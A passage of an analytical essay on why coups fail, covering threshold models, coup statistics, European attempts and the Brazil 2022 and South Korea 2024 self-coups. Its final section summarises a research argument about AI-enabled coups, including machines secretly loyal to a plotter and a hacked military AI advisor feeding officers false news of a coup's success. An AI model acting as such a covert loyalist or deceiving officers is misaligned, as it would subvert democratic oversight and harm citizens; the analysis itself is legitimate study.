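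The Turkish coup attempt of 2016 is also awkward for Singh's account. The plotters took over the state broadcaster and announced their victory, much as he would have advised. President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's phone, all the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that Singh was too quick to dismiss street demonstrations. Singh could reasonably reply that the crowds mattered because of what they showed the officers, but that would mean civilians can help decide a coup.

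### Ten commanders

A simple example, similar to the threshold models sociologists use for riots, shows how much can depend on one refusal. Suppose a country has ten commanders, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must have joined a coup before he will. The first commander's threshold is zero, the second's is one, and so on up to the tenth, whose threshold is nine. The first commander moves, so the second joins, then the third, until all ten have joined.

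Now suppose the second commander is slightly more cautious and wants to see two others join before he does. The first commander joins but nobody follows, because the second and third are each waiting for two others to join and the rest are waiting for more. Nine commanders now stay out, although eight of them are as willing to join as before.

| Situation | Thresholds | How many join |
|---|---|---|
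| Evenly spread | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Second commander more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Only the sixth more cautious | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| A strike makes everyone but the first more cautious | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 |
| The same strike, but three committed plotters | 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

The outcome also depends on which commander becomes more cautious. If only the sixth does, five join and five stay out. The army then splits in half, which may be worse for the country than a coup that succeeds or fails outright.

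The fourth row adds a general strike. Although the strike doesn't deprive the plotters of anything, every commander except the first now thinks the coup is a little riskier and wants one more colleague to join before he does. As a result, only the first commander joins. The other nine would all have joined without the strike, but an observer who counted only generals would conclude that those nine had defeated the coup and that the strikers had been irrelevant.

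In the last row, the same strike fails because three commanders are committed from the start. The others have thresholds of one to seven before the strike and two to eight after it. The fourth commander needs only two others to have joined, so he joins, and the rest follow in turn. To stop this coup at three, the strike would have to raise each of the other thresholds by three instead of one. Mass action that works through commanders can therefore stop a coup that starts with very few committed commanders but make no difference to one that starts with a few more.

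### What each officer weighs

Real commanders rarely get to watch one another join in order. They have to choose at about the same time and with poor information, a problem that economists study with what they call global games. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, have adapted a standard model of this kind to coups. A participant receives a benefit *b* if the coup succeeds and pays a cost *k* if it fails, while someone who stays out receives and pays nothing. If *P* is his estimate of the chance of success, he joins when

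*P* × *b* > (1 − *P*) × *k*, which is the same as *P* > *k* / (*b* + *k*).

An officer with as much to gain as to lose joins a coup if he thinks it is more likely to succeed than fail. If he would lose three times as much in defeat as he would gain in victory, he joins only if he thinks the chance of success is above 75 per cent.

The government's strength, θ, is the share of potential participants who must join to bring it down. A government at or below zero falls whatever people do, and one above one survives whatever they do. In between, the outcome depends on how many join. If all of them know θ exactly, they may all join because they expect everyone to, or all stay out because they expect nobody to, and the model can't tell us which. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that each person gets his own slightly inaccurate impression of θ, and joins only if the government looks weak enough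 to him. If these private impressions are accurate enough, the model has only one solution. When they become almost perfectly accurate, it is very simple, and the government falls if

θ ≤ *b* / (*b* + *k*).

If gain and loss are equal, plotters can bring down any government that half of the potential participants could overthrow. If the loss is three times the gain, they can bring down only governments that a quarter of the potential participants could overthrow.

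A refusal can affect every term in this calculation. When workers strike and the central bank withholds its money, the prize *b* shrinks, because the winners would take over a country they could not run. A head of state who promises to court-martial the plotters raises *k*. Loyal regiments raise θ, and news of any of these lowers *P*. This connects the two theories, because an officer who foresees that the new government will be unable to pay anyone has a reason to stay out of the coup even before the money runs out.

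Capozza expects fence-sitters to choose a side early because winners usually purge losers. For the same reason, a reputation for savagery can help plotters recruit, but officers will not join a junta they fear too much. In Algiers and in Spain, however, many fence-sitters waited, possibly because they feared the winners less than Capozza assumes.

The formulas should not be taken as precise predictions. Baker and colleagues note that global games have only limited support from laboratory experiments, and that a model of people who reason just a few steps ahead often explains participants' behaviour better. But an officer who reasons this way may be even more influenced by an obvious sign such as a silent railway station.

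### How civilians reach the officers

Two further models connect crowds with elites. Brett Casper and Scott Tyson published one in 2014, which Tyson and Smith summarise in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*. In this model, protesters and coup plotters each have to coordinate among themselves, and a government that is weak against one group tends to be weak against the other. A large protest therefore helps a coup by showing the plotters that they have a better chance.

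If protests against a government encourage officers to attack that government, protests against the plotters should discourage officers from joining them. This is an inference from the model, which concerns protests against a sitting government. By the same reasoning, elected governments may be in more danger when they are unpopular, even if most people would hate military rule. Officers may take protests over prices or corruption as a sign that nobody will turn out to defend the constitution.

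In Casper and Tyson's model one group learns from the other. Tyson and Smith study two groups that make their choices without seeing each other's actions. Opponents of a regime decide whether to rebel, and its adherents decide whether to support it. The regime survives if

*w* + λ*E* > *R*,

where *R* is the share of opponents who rebel, *E* the share of adherents who give support, λ the weight of adherents relative to opponents, and *w* the strength the regime has without anybody's help. Suppose *w* is 0.2 and λ is 0.5. If a fifth of the adherents turn out, the regime falls once 30 per cent of its opponents rebel. If four fifths turn out, 60 per cent have to rebel.

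The two groups also affect each other. Opponents are less willing to rebel when they expect many adherents to turn out, and adherents are more willing to turn out when they expect fewer rebels. In a coup against a democracy, we can treat the officers who might join as the opponents, and the officials, workers and soldiers who might defend the government as the adherents. A strike then adds the strikers to the government's side and also makes officers hesitate, which makes it safer for the next official to refuse.

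Tyson and Smith also find that both groups respond equally strongly to public information, even if one of them has much better private information. The better-informed group has to consider what everyone has heard because its members want to act together with people who know nothing else. This may help explain why broadcasts mattered in Algiers and Madrid even to officers who already knew what their head of state wanted. A general who had already heard the king's wishes by telephone learned from the king's address that every soldier with a radio now knew them too.

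These are models of how people would behave under certain assumptions, and neither tells us how large the effects are in real coups.

### What the counts of coups show

About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its own list of attempts with five others. The list started by Powell and Thyne has 475 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 235 succeeded. Singh counted 471 attempts and 238 successes between 1950 and 2000. For 1950 to 2017, the totals range from 409 to 530 and the success rates from 40 to 51 per cent, because scholars disagree about what counts as a coup.

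Singh concluded that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher ranks. He divided attempts into three groups, those from the top, usually by generals, those by majors and colonels, and those by captains, sergeants and enlisted men. About 200 of the attempts he listed came from the middle and lower groups. Albrecht and colleagues used newspapers and academic works to identify the leaders of 477 attempts, and sorted them by political position instead of rank. They classify officers as elite if they belong to the ruling circle, for example as defence minister, chief of staff or member of a junta. They classify all other officers, including generals outside that circle, as combat officers.

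Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their coup attempts (roughly 146 of 191) and combat officers in 29 per cent (roughly 83 of 286). Albrecht and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days.

Albrecht and colleagues explain the gap much as Singh does, arguing that senior officers know more people, can coordinate better, and can make a coup look settled. Sutton suggests instead that higher-ranking officers may simply command more troops. I doubt that this accounts for most of the gap, because Singh points out that majors and colonels command the fighting units, and Capozza describes the success rate as highest for the people with the least firepower.

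But the dependence theory can also explain the gap. Officials and soldiers are used to obeying a defence minister, so after the seizure he has to win over fewer of them than a rebellious colonel does. The figures show that insiders have a large advantage, but they don't show whether it comes from what colleagues expect of them or from the habit of obeying them.

They also come from countries very different from those examined so far. Only 15 of the 477 attempts took place in Europe, and 4 of those succeeded. Generals helped lead the attempts of 1920, 1961 and 1981, and all three failed.

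A deeper problem with all these counts is that plotters choose when to act. Baker and colleagues report that coup attempts have become rarer over the decades while the success rate has stayed fairly stable. Possible explanations include stronger governments, smaller rewards and changes in how people communicate. Capozza's explanation is that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. If so, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and we can learn little from it about the governments they attack.

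If he is right, comparing successful coups with failed ones cannot show how much refusal protects a country. A country whose workers and generals would certainly refuse should see few attempts, and those few should come from people who think they can get round the refusal. Singh could be right that demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup once it is under way, and still underestimate how much the fear of demonstrations deters plotters.

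The figures also leave out some elite refusals. Powell and Thyne examined 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists and rejected about 800. In 167 of the rejected cases, nobody had openly challenged the leader, and most of these were plots and rumours. They had good reason to exclude them, since governments often invent plots. But this means that if a real conspiracy ends because a general it needs refuses to join, the data don't include his successful refusal.

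### The case studies of resistance

The evidence for mass resistance consists mostly of case studies. Zunes compares twelve cases in six pairs. He asks the same questions about each, including who the plotters were, how large and diverse the resistance was, whether anyone had planned it, how nonviolent it remained, how the security forces behaved and what the long-term results were.

He chose only coups that people resisted. This leaves out coups that failed while the public stayed at home, as in Spain, and coups that succeeded because nobody objected. He can therefore compare resistance movements, but he can't tell us how often resistance changes the outcome.

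Only eight of the twelve cases bear directly on whether resistance can stop a coup. In Venezuela in 1958 and Mali in 1991, soldiers overthrew dictators and claimed to be acting for democracy. In Sudan and Egypt, uprisings led to coups of this sort, and anti-democratic ones followed a few years later. Of the remaining eight cases, six, including the Soviet Union, Algiers and Burkina Faso in 2015, are in groups about reversing a coup, blocking it or defending a new democracy. Only Honduras and the Maldives appear as failures of resistance. This does not mean that resistance works three times out of four. Sharp and Jenkins (2003) is an even weaker basis for estimating a success rate, because all three coup attempts it describes, in 1920, 1961 and 1991, failed.

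Zunes counts more than a dozen episodes of popular resistance to coups since the late 1970s, not all successful, and elsewhere mentions dozens in recent decades. Powell and Thyne's list has 240 failed attempts between 1950 and 2017. Even if popular resistance defeated dozens of these, most must have failed for other reasons. Zunes himself says this of most of the failed coups in a 2016 study by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights.

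Mass refusal can still matter, but only in coups that last long enough for the public to act, as Kapp's did. When loyal troops arrest the plotters within an hour or two, the public has no time to do anything. The published totals do not count the longer coups separately.

### The three attempts compared

We can compare the three European attempts more closely because we know the order of events. The dependence theory explains a failure better if the plotters lacked something essential and began to give way while their troops still obeyed them. The coordination theory explains it better if their officers deserted or held back before anything had run short. The table groups the refusals by what they did and who refused.

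| | Took away something the plotters needed | Changed what officers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Mass noncooperation | 1920: trains, newspapers, electricity | 1920: the general strike, as a sign to police and troops that Kapp was losing; 1961: conscripts' hostility, the one-hour strike |
| Elite defection | 1920: undersecretaries' signatures; 1961: transport aircraft, if base commanders let them go; 1981: the armoured division | 1961: de Gaulle's order; 1981: the king's calls, the loyal regional commanders |

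The Kapp Putsch is the best case for the dependence theory, because Kapp started bargaining with the unions while his troops still obeyed him. The coordination theory better explains the last day, when soldiers and police abandoned him. The general strike probably contributed to both the bargaining and the defections.

In Algiers, only the loss of the transport aircraft fits the dependence theory, because no change of opinion could bring them back once they had gone. The rest of the failure fits the coordination theory, since most commanders held back before the plotters ran short of anything else.

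The Spanish attempt is close to a pure coordination game, because it ended before any shortage could have mattered. Even the loss of the armoured division began when Juste stopped believing that the king was behind the operation. The king's order had the same effect on the captains general as the higher thresholds in the example. It made a few commanders firmly unwilling to join, and those who had been waiting for them had nobody to follow.

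### Where mass and elite refusal differ

The distinction between mass and elite refusal is most useful for judging how quickly a refusal works and how plotters can get around it. A king with a telephone can act within an hour, unless plotters cut his line or arrest him. A strike takes days, but they can't arrest a whole workforce.

The distinction between mass and elite refusal is less useful for explaining how a refusal weakens a coup, because both kinds appear in both columns of the table. A general who keeps his division at home deprives the plotters of troops and gives his colleagues a reason to hesitate. Railway workers who strike deprive the plotters of trains and also give others a reason to hesitate.

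Commanders also behave like a crowd when there are enough of them, as Spain's undecided captains general did. In the example of the ten commanders, caution by the second stops the coup at once, while caution by the tenth would still leave nine on the plotters' side. The two have the same rank, so the second matters more only because of his place in the sequence, which he may not know.

Elite and mass refusal are hardest to tell apart inside a single unit. A colonel considering a coup has to guess what other colonels will do and whether his own drivers and signallers will obey him. If he stays out because he expects them to disobey, scholars will count his decision as elite defection, although the soldiers who caused it never had to refuse an order.

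## Two recent tests in Brazil and South Korea

The attempts in Brazil in 2022 and South Korea in 2024 were self-coups. The head of state was behind both, whereas the Spanish plotters of 1981 had falsely claimed such backing. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro sounded out his three service chiefs about a plan to stay in office after losing an election. Two refused, and the army chief's refusal was probably pivotal. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law after consulting very few people, and some of those who received his orders then stalled. The attempt failed narrowly, because lawmakers, citizens and reluctant soldiers all obstructed it.

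### What Bolsonaro asked of his commanders

Bolsonaro lost the run-off of 30 October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was due to take office on 1 January. The most detailed account of Bolsonaro's meetings with the commanders comes from Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, who headed the air force. The federal police (Polícia Federal) questioned him as a witness in February 2024 and recorded his statement in *Termo de Depoimento Nº 603105/2024* (2024).

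On 1 November, by his account, the three service chiefs, the defence minister and the government's chief lawyer told Bolsonaro there had been no fraud. The lawyer added that there was no legal way to contest the result. Bolsonaro seemed resigned until the middle of the month, when he obtained a study in which a private institute claimed to have found faults in the older voting machines. He summoned the chiefs to see it. Baptista Júnior told him it was badly written and full of technical errors. One of his colonels then reproduced the fault and found it could not have affected the result.

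Bolsonaro also raised the possibility of using emergency powers. One was an operation to "guarantee law and order", in which the president sends soldiers to do police work. Another was a state of defence, which restricts some civil rights. Baptista Júnior told him that neither would keep him in power after 1 January.

On 7 December Bolsonaro showed a draft decree to the defence minister, General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, and to the army and navy chiefs. According to the police, the draft ordered a new election and the arrest of several senior figures in the judiciary. Some accounts say all three service chiefs attended, but Baptista Júnior testified that he was teaching cadets in São Paulo state.

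A week later Nogueira called all three to his office and said he had a draft for them to read and revise. Baptista Júnior asked whether it would stop the elected president from taking office. Nogueira said nothing. Baptista Júnior said he would not even accept the document, and he left the room soon afterwards.

| Service | Chief | Response to the plan | Outcome for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes | Refused | Testified as a witness |
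| Navy | Admiral Almir Garnier | Offered his troops, according to the other two; he denies it | 24 years in prison |
| Air force | Lieutenant-Brigadier Baptista Júnior | Refused | Testified as a witness |

Freire Gomes gave the police a similar account. A Gazeta do Acre (2024) reports that both men said they rejected the proposal several times and that Garnier had put his troops at Bolsonaro's disposal. Baptista Júnior remembers Freire Gomes telling Bolsonaro that he would have to arrest him if he went ahead, but Brasil de Fato (2024) notes that the two statements differ on this threat.

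### How good the evidence is

Both witnesses had reasons to describe themselves as firm. An officer who had encouraged the plan could have been tried alongside Garnier, and neither man told the public at the time what Bolsonaro had proposed. Their statements became public only in March 2024, when the Supreme Court released them.

The plotters' own messages are better evidence, because they wrote them before anyone was preparing for a trial. On 15 December, the day after the meeting in Nogueira's office, General Walter Braga Netto, a former defence minister who had been Bolsonaro's running mate, messaged Ailton Barros, a former army major. He told Barros to praise Garnier, attack Baptista Júnior, and make life hell for Baptista Júnior and his family. This fits the commanders' account of who had agreed and who had refused.

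Barros belonged to a group that the Supreme Court later convicted of spreading disinformation. According to Correio Braziliense's *Militares golpistas vão para a cadeia* (2026), investigators found that the group had also organised online attacks to pressure the commanders into joining. Baptista Júnior received thousands of abusive messages and eventually suspended his account.

Baptista Júnior seems to have wanted Bolsonaro to know exactly where he stood. On 16 December he met General Augusto Heleno, the president's security minister, at a graduation ceremony. Heleno asked for a seat on an air force plane because Bolsonaro had called him to an urgent weekend meeting. Baptista Júnior took him aside, told him the air force would not support any break with democracy and asked him to repeat this to the president. He then flew Heleno back to Brasília himself.

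### What the courts decided

On 11 September 2025 a Supreme Court panel voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro on five counts, including an attempted coup, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. Euronews' *Jubel in Brasília nach Bolsonaros Verurteilung wegen Putschversuchs* (2025) reports that Braga Netto received 26 years and Garnier 24. *Brazil Navy Ex-Chief Gets 24 Years for Coup Plot* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Garnier is the only head of a service among those convicted and that the court's reach is contested.

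The judges also had to work out who had supplied the legal arguments. Congresso em Foco (2026) published a document prepared for a confrontation in court between Freire Gomes and Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's justice minister. It covers Torres's role as legal adviser on the emergency measures and the similarity between the draft shown on 7 December and one that the police later found in his home. Freire Gomes recalled Torres attending one or two of the meetings at most.

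The sentences became final in November 2025. Military prosecutors have since asked the Superior Military Court to strip Bolsonaro, Garnier and three generals of their ranks, according to Gazeta News' *STM mantém ministro em julgamento de perda de patente de Bolsonaro* (2026). Bolsonaro has applied to have his conviction annulled. The prosecutor general opposed this in November 2026, and Veja's *Tudo o que se sabe sobre a revisão criminal de Jair Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that the request is waiting for the full court.

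### The riot of 8 January 2023

On 8 January 2023, a crowd of Bolsonaro's supporters wrecked Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential offices in Brasília. Lula had been president for a week, and Bolsonaro was in the United States. Many rioters hoped the army would step in, but most held no position in the state, so the riot alone would not meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt. The courts treated it as a late episode in the same conspiracy, and some convictions in the coup cases include damage to public property.

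The riot and the December plan need separate explanations. Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior had refused more than three weeks before the riot, and both had left their posts by the time it happened. Security forces cleared the buildings on the day of the riot. Some officers failed to act, but their inaction helped the rioters. In December 2025 the Supreme Court convicted five former leaders of the capital's military police of neglecting their duties that day.

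### Whether the army chief's refusal was pivotal

The refusals came while Bolsonaro was still looking for support, and his allies then tried to bully Baptista Júnior into changing his mind. Bolsonaro never signed the decree. According to Radio Universidad de Chile's *Bolsonaro fue condenado a 27 años de cárcel en un día histórico* (2025), the plotters apparently did not carry out their plan because the military leadership would not support it.

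Garnier's offer provides a rough test of which service mattered. If his account is false and the other two commanders' accounts are right, Bolsonaro had the navy and still did not act. To enforce the decree, Bolsonaro needed soldiers across a very large country, and most of them belonged to the army. Baptista Júnior told the police that Freire Gomes's stance as army chief was decisive and that the coup would "possibly" have succeeded if Freire Gomes had agreed. Baptista Júnior's own refusal was probably not pivotal, though it must have been easier for each man to refuse because the other did too.

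Bolsonaro might have found another general. On 9 December he met Estevam Theophilo, the head of the army's land operations command. The police alleged that Theophilo had agreed to lead the troops if Bolsonaro signed the decree, but the Supreme Court acquitted him. It is therefore uncertain whether a willing substitute existed, and also whether the army would have followed one over its chief's objections.

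Freire Gomes's refusal very probably stopped the coup from starting. It is less certain that the coup would have succeeded with his help. Bolsonaro would still have had to govern against the courts and the half of the electorate that had just voted for Lula. Unions and officials might also have refused, but the coup never got far enough to test them. Before the riot, the crowds on the streets mostly supported Bolsonaro, camping outside barracks to demand that the army intervene.

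Scholars might well leave a conspiracy that ended this way off their lists of coup attempts, but Brazilian law allowed the judges to convict the plotters of attempting a coup.

### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon had no election to overturn, but his party was in the minority in the National Assembly, and he accused the opposition of paralysing the government and siding with North Korea. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. The Assembly had 300 members, so to keep martial law in force, Yoon had to prevent 151 of them from meeting and voting to end it.

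| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.27 p.m., 3 December 2024 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10.50 p.m. | Police begin closing the Assembly's gates |
| 11 p.m. | A decree takes effect that bans political activity, including the Assembly's, as well as strikes and rallies |
| 11.05 to 11.35 p.m. | Police let members in, then shut the gates again |
| 11.50 p.m. | Special forces start landing by helicopter in the Assembly grounds |
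| 12.35 a.m., 4 December | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 1 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to demand an end to martial law |
| 1.10 a.m. onwards | Soldiers begin to leave |
| 4.30 a.m. | Yoon announces that he is lifting martial law, and the cabinet approves |

Thousands of people went to the Assembly within an hour or two of the broadcast, many after opposition politicians called for help online. They argued with the police, stood in front of military vehicles and helped members over the fence. The 67-year-old Speaker climbed over it too. Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Eighteen of the members who voted against Yoon's decree were from his own party.

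The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) accurately describes the lawmakers as breaking through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police, but the police let members in for half an hour, and the soldiers fired no shots.

### Orders that stopped on the way down

Much of the delay came from officers whose cooperation was taken for granted in Yoon's plan. The helicopters needed permission to cross restricted airspace over central Seoul, and the Capital Defence Command officers who controlled that airspace held them up for about forty minutes because no one would explain what the flights were for. This may have been ordinary caution, and it didn't require anyone to defy the president.

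General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned him at about half past twelve, said there was not yet a quorum and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak's men did not do it. Yoon denies giving such an order. Kwak was facing prosecution himself and had reason to stress his restraint, and one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak had passed the instruction on to him. The order may therefore have failed lower down the chain of command than Kwak suggested.

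Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command is a more convincing witness, because the Constitutional Court itself called him and he had less at stake. He testified that his general ordered him to go in and bring out the lawmakers. He replied that his unit could not do this alone, and told the troops following him not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, described an administrative refusal. He said that Yoon told him to help the military's counterintelligence command round people up, and that he took no action after hearing a list of names that included the Speaker and the leaders of both main parties.

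The behaviour of ordinary soldiers is harder to interpret. Many moved slowly and avoided hurting people, and some counterintelligence troops sent to the election commission reportedly waited in convenience stores and at motorway rest areas. Some probably did not know what they were supposed to do. Like the conscripts in Algeria, the soldiers may have looked more defiant than they were because their orders were late or vague.

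Documents may never show who gave which orders. According to the Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence*, the charges against Yoon included telling an army commander to delete records from secure military phones.

### Which refusal was pivotal in Seoul

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that he had no legal grounds for martial law and had not followed the required procedure. It also found that the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

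The court was probably right to name both. The special forces' restraint was pivotal, because people armed with furniture and fire extinguishers could not have stopped them from carrying out the order that Kwak described. The soldiers had almost half an hour between entering the building and the vote, and they needed to remove only 40 of the 190 members.

But the same reluctant soldiers might have succeeded if nobody had come to the Assembly. They could have walked through unlocked doors and occupied the chamber before most members arrived, without hurting anyone. Because of the crowd and the staff, soldiers who wanted to obey had to use violence against unarmed people. The crowd and the staff also delayed the soldiers, but there was so little time to spare that the coup might not have failed without the forty minutes' wait for the helicopters.

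The vote then gave the officers a lawful reason to leave. Without it, the soldiers might have stayed until morning while Yoon sent reinforcements. We can be fairly confident that the attempt would have succeeded, at least for some days, if any one of the crowd, the soldiers' restraint and the vote had been missing, but we have no good way to rank the three by importance.

Yoon maintains that he never meant to seize control. In a speech nine days later, he asked how an insurrection could last two hours and said he had sent only a few hundred soldiers to keep order. If that were true, there would have been no coup for anyone's refusal to defeat. But his claim is hard to reconcile with a decree that banned the Assembly's activities, and the Constitutional Court didn't accept it. A criminal court later sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he was appealing the sentence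 in July 2026.

Refusals to work played no part in the night's events. One of the two main union federations called an indefinite general strike for the morning of 4 December, by which time Yoon had already given in. The strike may have added to the pressure for his impeachment ten days later.

### When the plotter is the superior

Freire Gomes and Kwak defied their commanders-in-chief, whereas the Spanish generals who kept their troops in barracks were obeying theirs. Brazil's constitution puts the armed forces under the president's supreme authority and lets him appoint the head of each service. Fux (2024), the Supreme Court judge who later voted to acquit Bolsonaro, cites these articles in a vote on the military's role.

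In an ordinary coup, an undecided commander keeps his troops where they are, which hurt the plotters in Algiers. In a self-coup, the orders arrive through the normal chain of command, so an undecided commander tends to carry them out. The South Korean units did go to the Assembly. Officers in this position often refuse by stalling, because a slow officer is much harder to punish than a defiant one. In the coordination theory's terms, everyone starts on the plotter's side, and each officer has to guess whether enough others will leave it.

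A sitting president can also replace people who refuse. Bolsonaro had appointed all three of his service chiefs, and he could have dismissed Freire Gomes. But with only weeks left in office, he would have had to find a successor the army would obey, and a sudden dismissal would have alarmed the country. The approaching handover also helped the refusers because everyone knew the date on which the commanders would have a new superior. By 10 December, Baptista Júnior was publicly congratulating the man Lula had chosen to succeed him. Yoon, by contrast, had more than two years left in his term.

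Both presidents tried to make their plans look legal, because an officer who believes an order is lawful has little reason to refuse it. A Gazeta do Acre describes Torres as a kind of "legal translator" for the three commanders. Yoon later falsified the martial law proclamation to hide that he had not properly consulted his cabinet, then destroyed it. People who want to refuse need some other lawful authority to point to. The conscripts in Algeria could point to de Gaulle, Baptista Júnior to the end of Bolsonaro's term, and the officers in Seoul to the Assembly's vote.

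Legal command can also outlast the coup. In early January 2025, after Yoon had been suspended from office, the Presidential Security Service used barricades and human chains to stop investigators from arresting him. Later that month, most of the guards stood aside and the investigators took him into custody. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included obstructing the arrest. According to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*, the ruling is likely to affect his other trials because it confirms that the investigators had the authority to arrest him.

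The two presidents dealt with the risk of refusal in opposite ways. Bolsonaro asked his commanders first, which gave them weeks to say no in private. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before his martial law broadcast, and several of them, including the prime minister, testified that he only told them his decision. He failed to call nine others or told them too late. Almost nobody could stop him beforehand, but he still needed several hundred soldiers to enter the National Assembly and carry lawmakers out.

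## What remains of soldiers' and commanders' refusal when machines enforce

Yoon's attempt failed partly because special forces already inside the National Assembly did not drag the lawmakers out. Robots doing the same job would stop only if someone had designed them to. No army or police force is known to have such robots in late 2026. Their current machines still need people, but fewer for each task, which could weaken soldiers' refusal long before machines replace soldiers altogether. Commanders' refusal is easier to preserve because it depends largely on how many people have to approve an order.

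### The end of conscription

Rank-and-file refusal had already become a somewhat weaker check on coups before armies had armed robots. Most of the French soldiers in Algeria in 1961 were conscripts, but many democracies have since stopped conscripting. Britain called up its last men in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, France and Spain discharged their last conscripts in 2001, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. Finland and South Korea kept it, and Sweden and Lithuania have brought it back.

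Conscripts have no military career to lose and usually want to go home, while career soldiers depend on their superiors for promotion and are more likely to share their outlook, as many officers in Algiers did. Armies have also shrunk. France had more than twice as many soldiers in Algeria in 1961 as it now has in all its armed forces.

The end of conscription probably made mass refusal in the army less likely but not impossible, because volunteers can refuse too. The German army of 1920 already consisted of volunteers, and one of its battalions mutinied against Kapp. South Korea's special forces are mostly career soldiers, and they stalled. Conscripts can also obey, as the largely conscript troops who occupied Valencia for General Milans did in 1981.

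### The argument that AI removes the check

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, that automation could remove this check altogether. Their argument about the military has four steps:

1. A coup needs the cooperation of human soldiers.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could control robots and drones that replace those soldiers.
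3. The machines could be loyal to one person or a small group.
4. One person could therefore carry out a coup that soldiers would have refused to join.

They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and controlling military systems. They concede that the AI of 2025 fell far short of this, but note that many researchers and industry leaders think it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They think mature democracies rarely face military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If the first three steps are right, the conclusion follows, at least for a country that has automated enough of its forces, but critics can question each of the three.

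### Whether a coup needs many soldiers

Plotters have never needed most of the army. Forethought itself points out that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Tejero took the Spanish parliament with about 320 guards. A plotter who can find a few hundred willing men has little need for robots, so automation may change less than the argument suggests.

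However, a few battalions are enough only if everyone else stands aside, and so far people have had to decide to do that. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson imagines an army in which 10 per cent of the machines are secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent do nothing during a constitutional crisis. He thinks this would be enough for a coup.

Engineers might well design machines to do nothing when two authorities give conflicting orders, because that seems safe. But this would help any plotter who has a few loyal units, just as the generals' neutrality helped Kapp in 1920.

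Naunihal Singh's theory, which Davidson finds fairly compelling, is that officers join the side they expect to win. If that is right, plotters could use AI to help a coup succeed without any robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Opponents who hear a radio announcement can contradict it, but they would not hear advice given privately to each officer. Officers could still consult one another, as Spain's captains general did by telephone for most of the night.

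### Whether machines can replace soldiers

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the best reasons to doubt that they can. He argues that AI works well in business because stable institutions, such as common technical standards and enforceable contracts, give companies plenty of representative data and broad agreement about what they want. War offers neither, because it is rare and chaotic, people disagree about its aims, and the enemy deliberately does things the AI wasn't trained on.

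Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's plan for an automated missile defence. Parnas argued that nobody could write reliable software for a battle whose conditions they could not know or rehearse. Military software normally becomes reliable only because people repair it in the field, and a missile war would be over too quickly for that.

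Lindsay expects armies that use more AI to need more people, because someone has to supply the data, maintain the systems and decide what to do with their predictions. If he is right, automation would move the power to refuse from infantrymen to technicians.

A coup has several of the features that make war hard to automate. Coups are rare, the people involved disagree about who is entitled to give orders, and opponents improvise. For example, probably no one would have trained a robot to deal with parliamentary staff who pile up furniture and spray fire extinguishers.

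But enforcing orders at home can be much more predictable than fighting a war. The streets are mapped, the state has records on its residents, and a crowd rarely has drones or jamming equipment. Lindsay thinks AI will work best where institutions are strong, and he calls the combination of surveillance, censorship and internal security a "sweet spot" for it. So his argument is reassuring about robot armies fighting each other, but not about robots policing a capital.

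He also describes the AI systems of 2023 as machines for statistical prediction and dismisses AI with general human abilities as science fiction, whereas Forethought's argument assumes that such AI exists. His objections are a good reason to expect armies to automate slowly and unevenly, but they do not show that full replacement is impossible.

Even capable robots would probably be better at some parts of a coup than others. Threatening a crowd takes much less dexterity than carrying 40 struggling lawmakers out of a building. Davidson expects a president with loyal drones to use no more force than he needs, because he would still want people to regard him as legitimate. The president would order the drones to send protesters home and probably not have them shoot everyone. Drones might be able to disperse protesters well before robots could clear a parliament without killing anybody.

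### Whose orders the machines would follow

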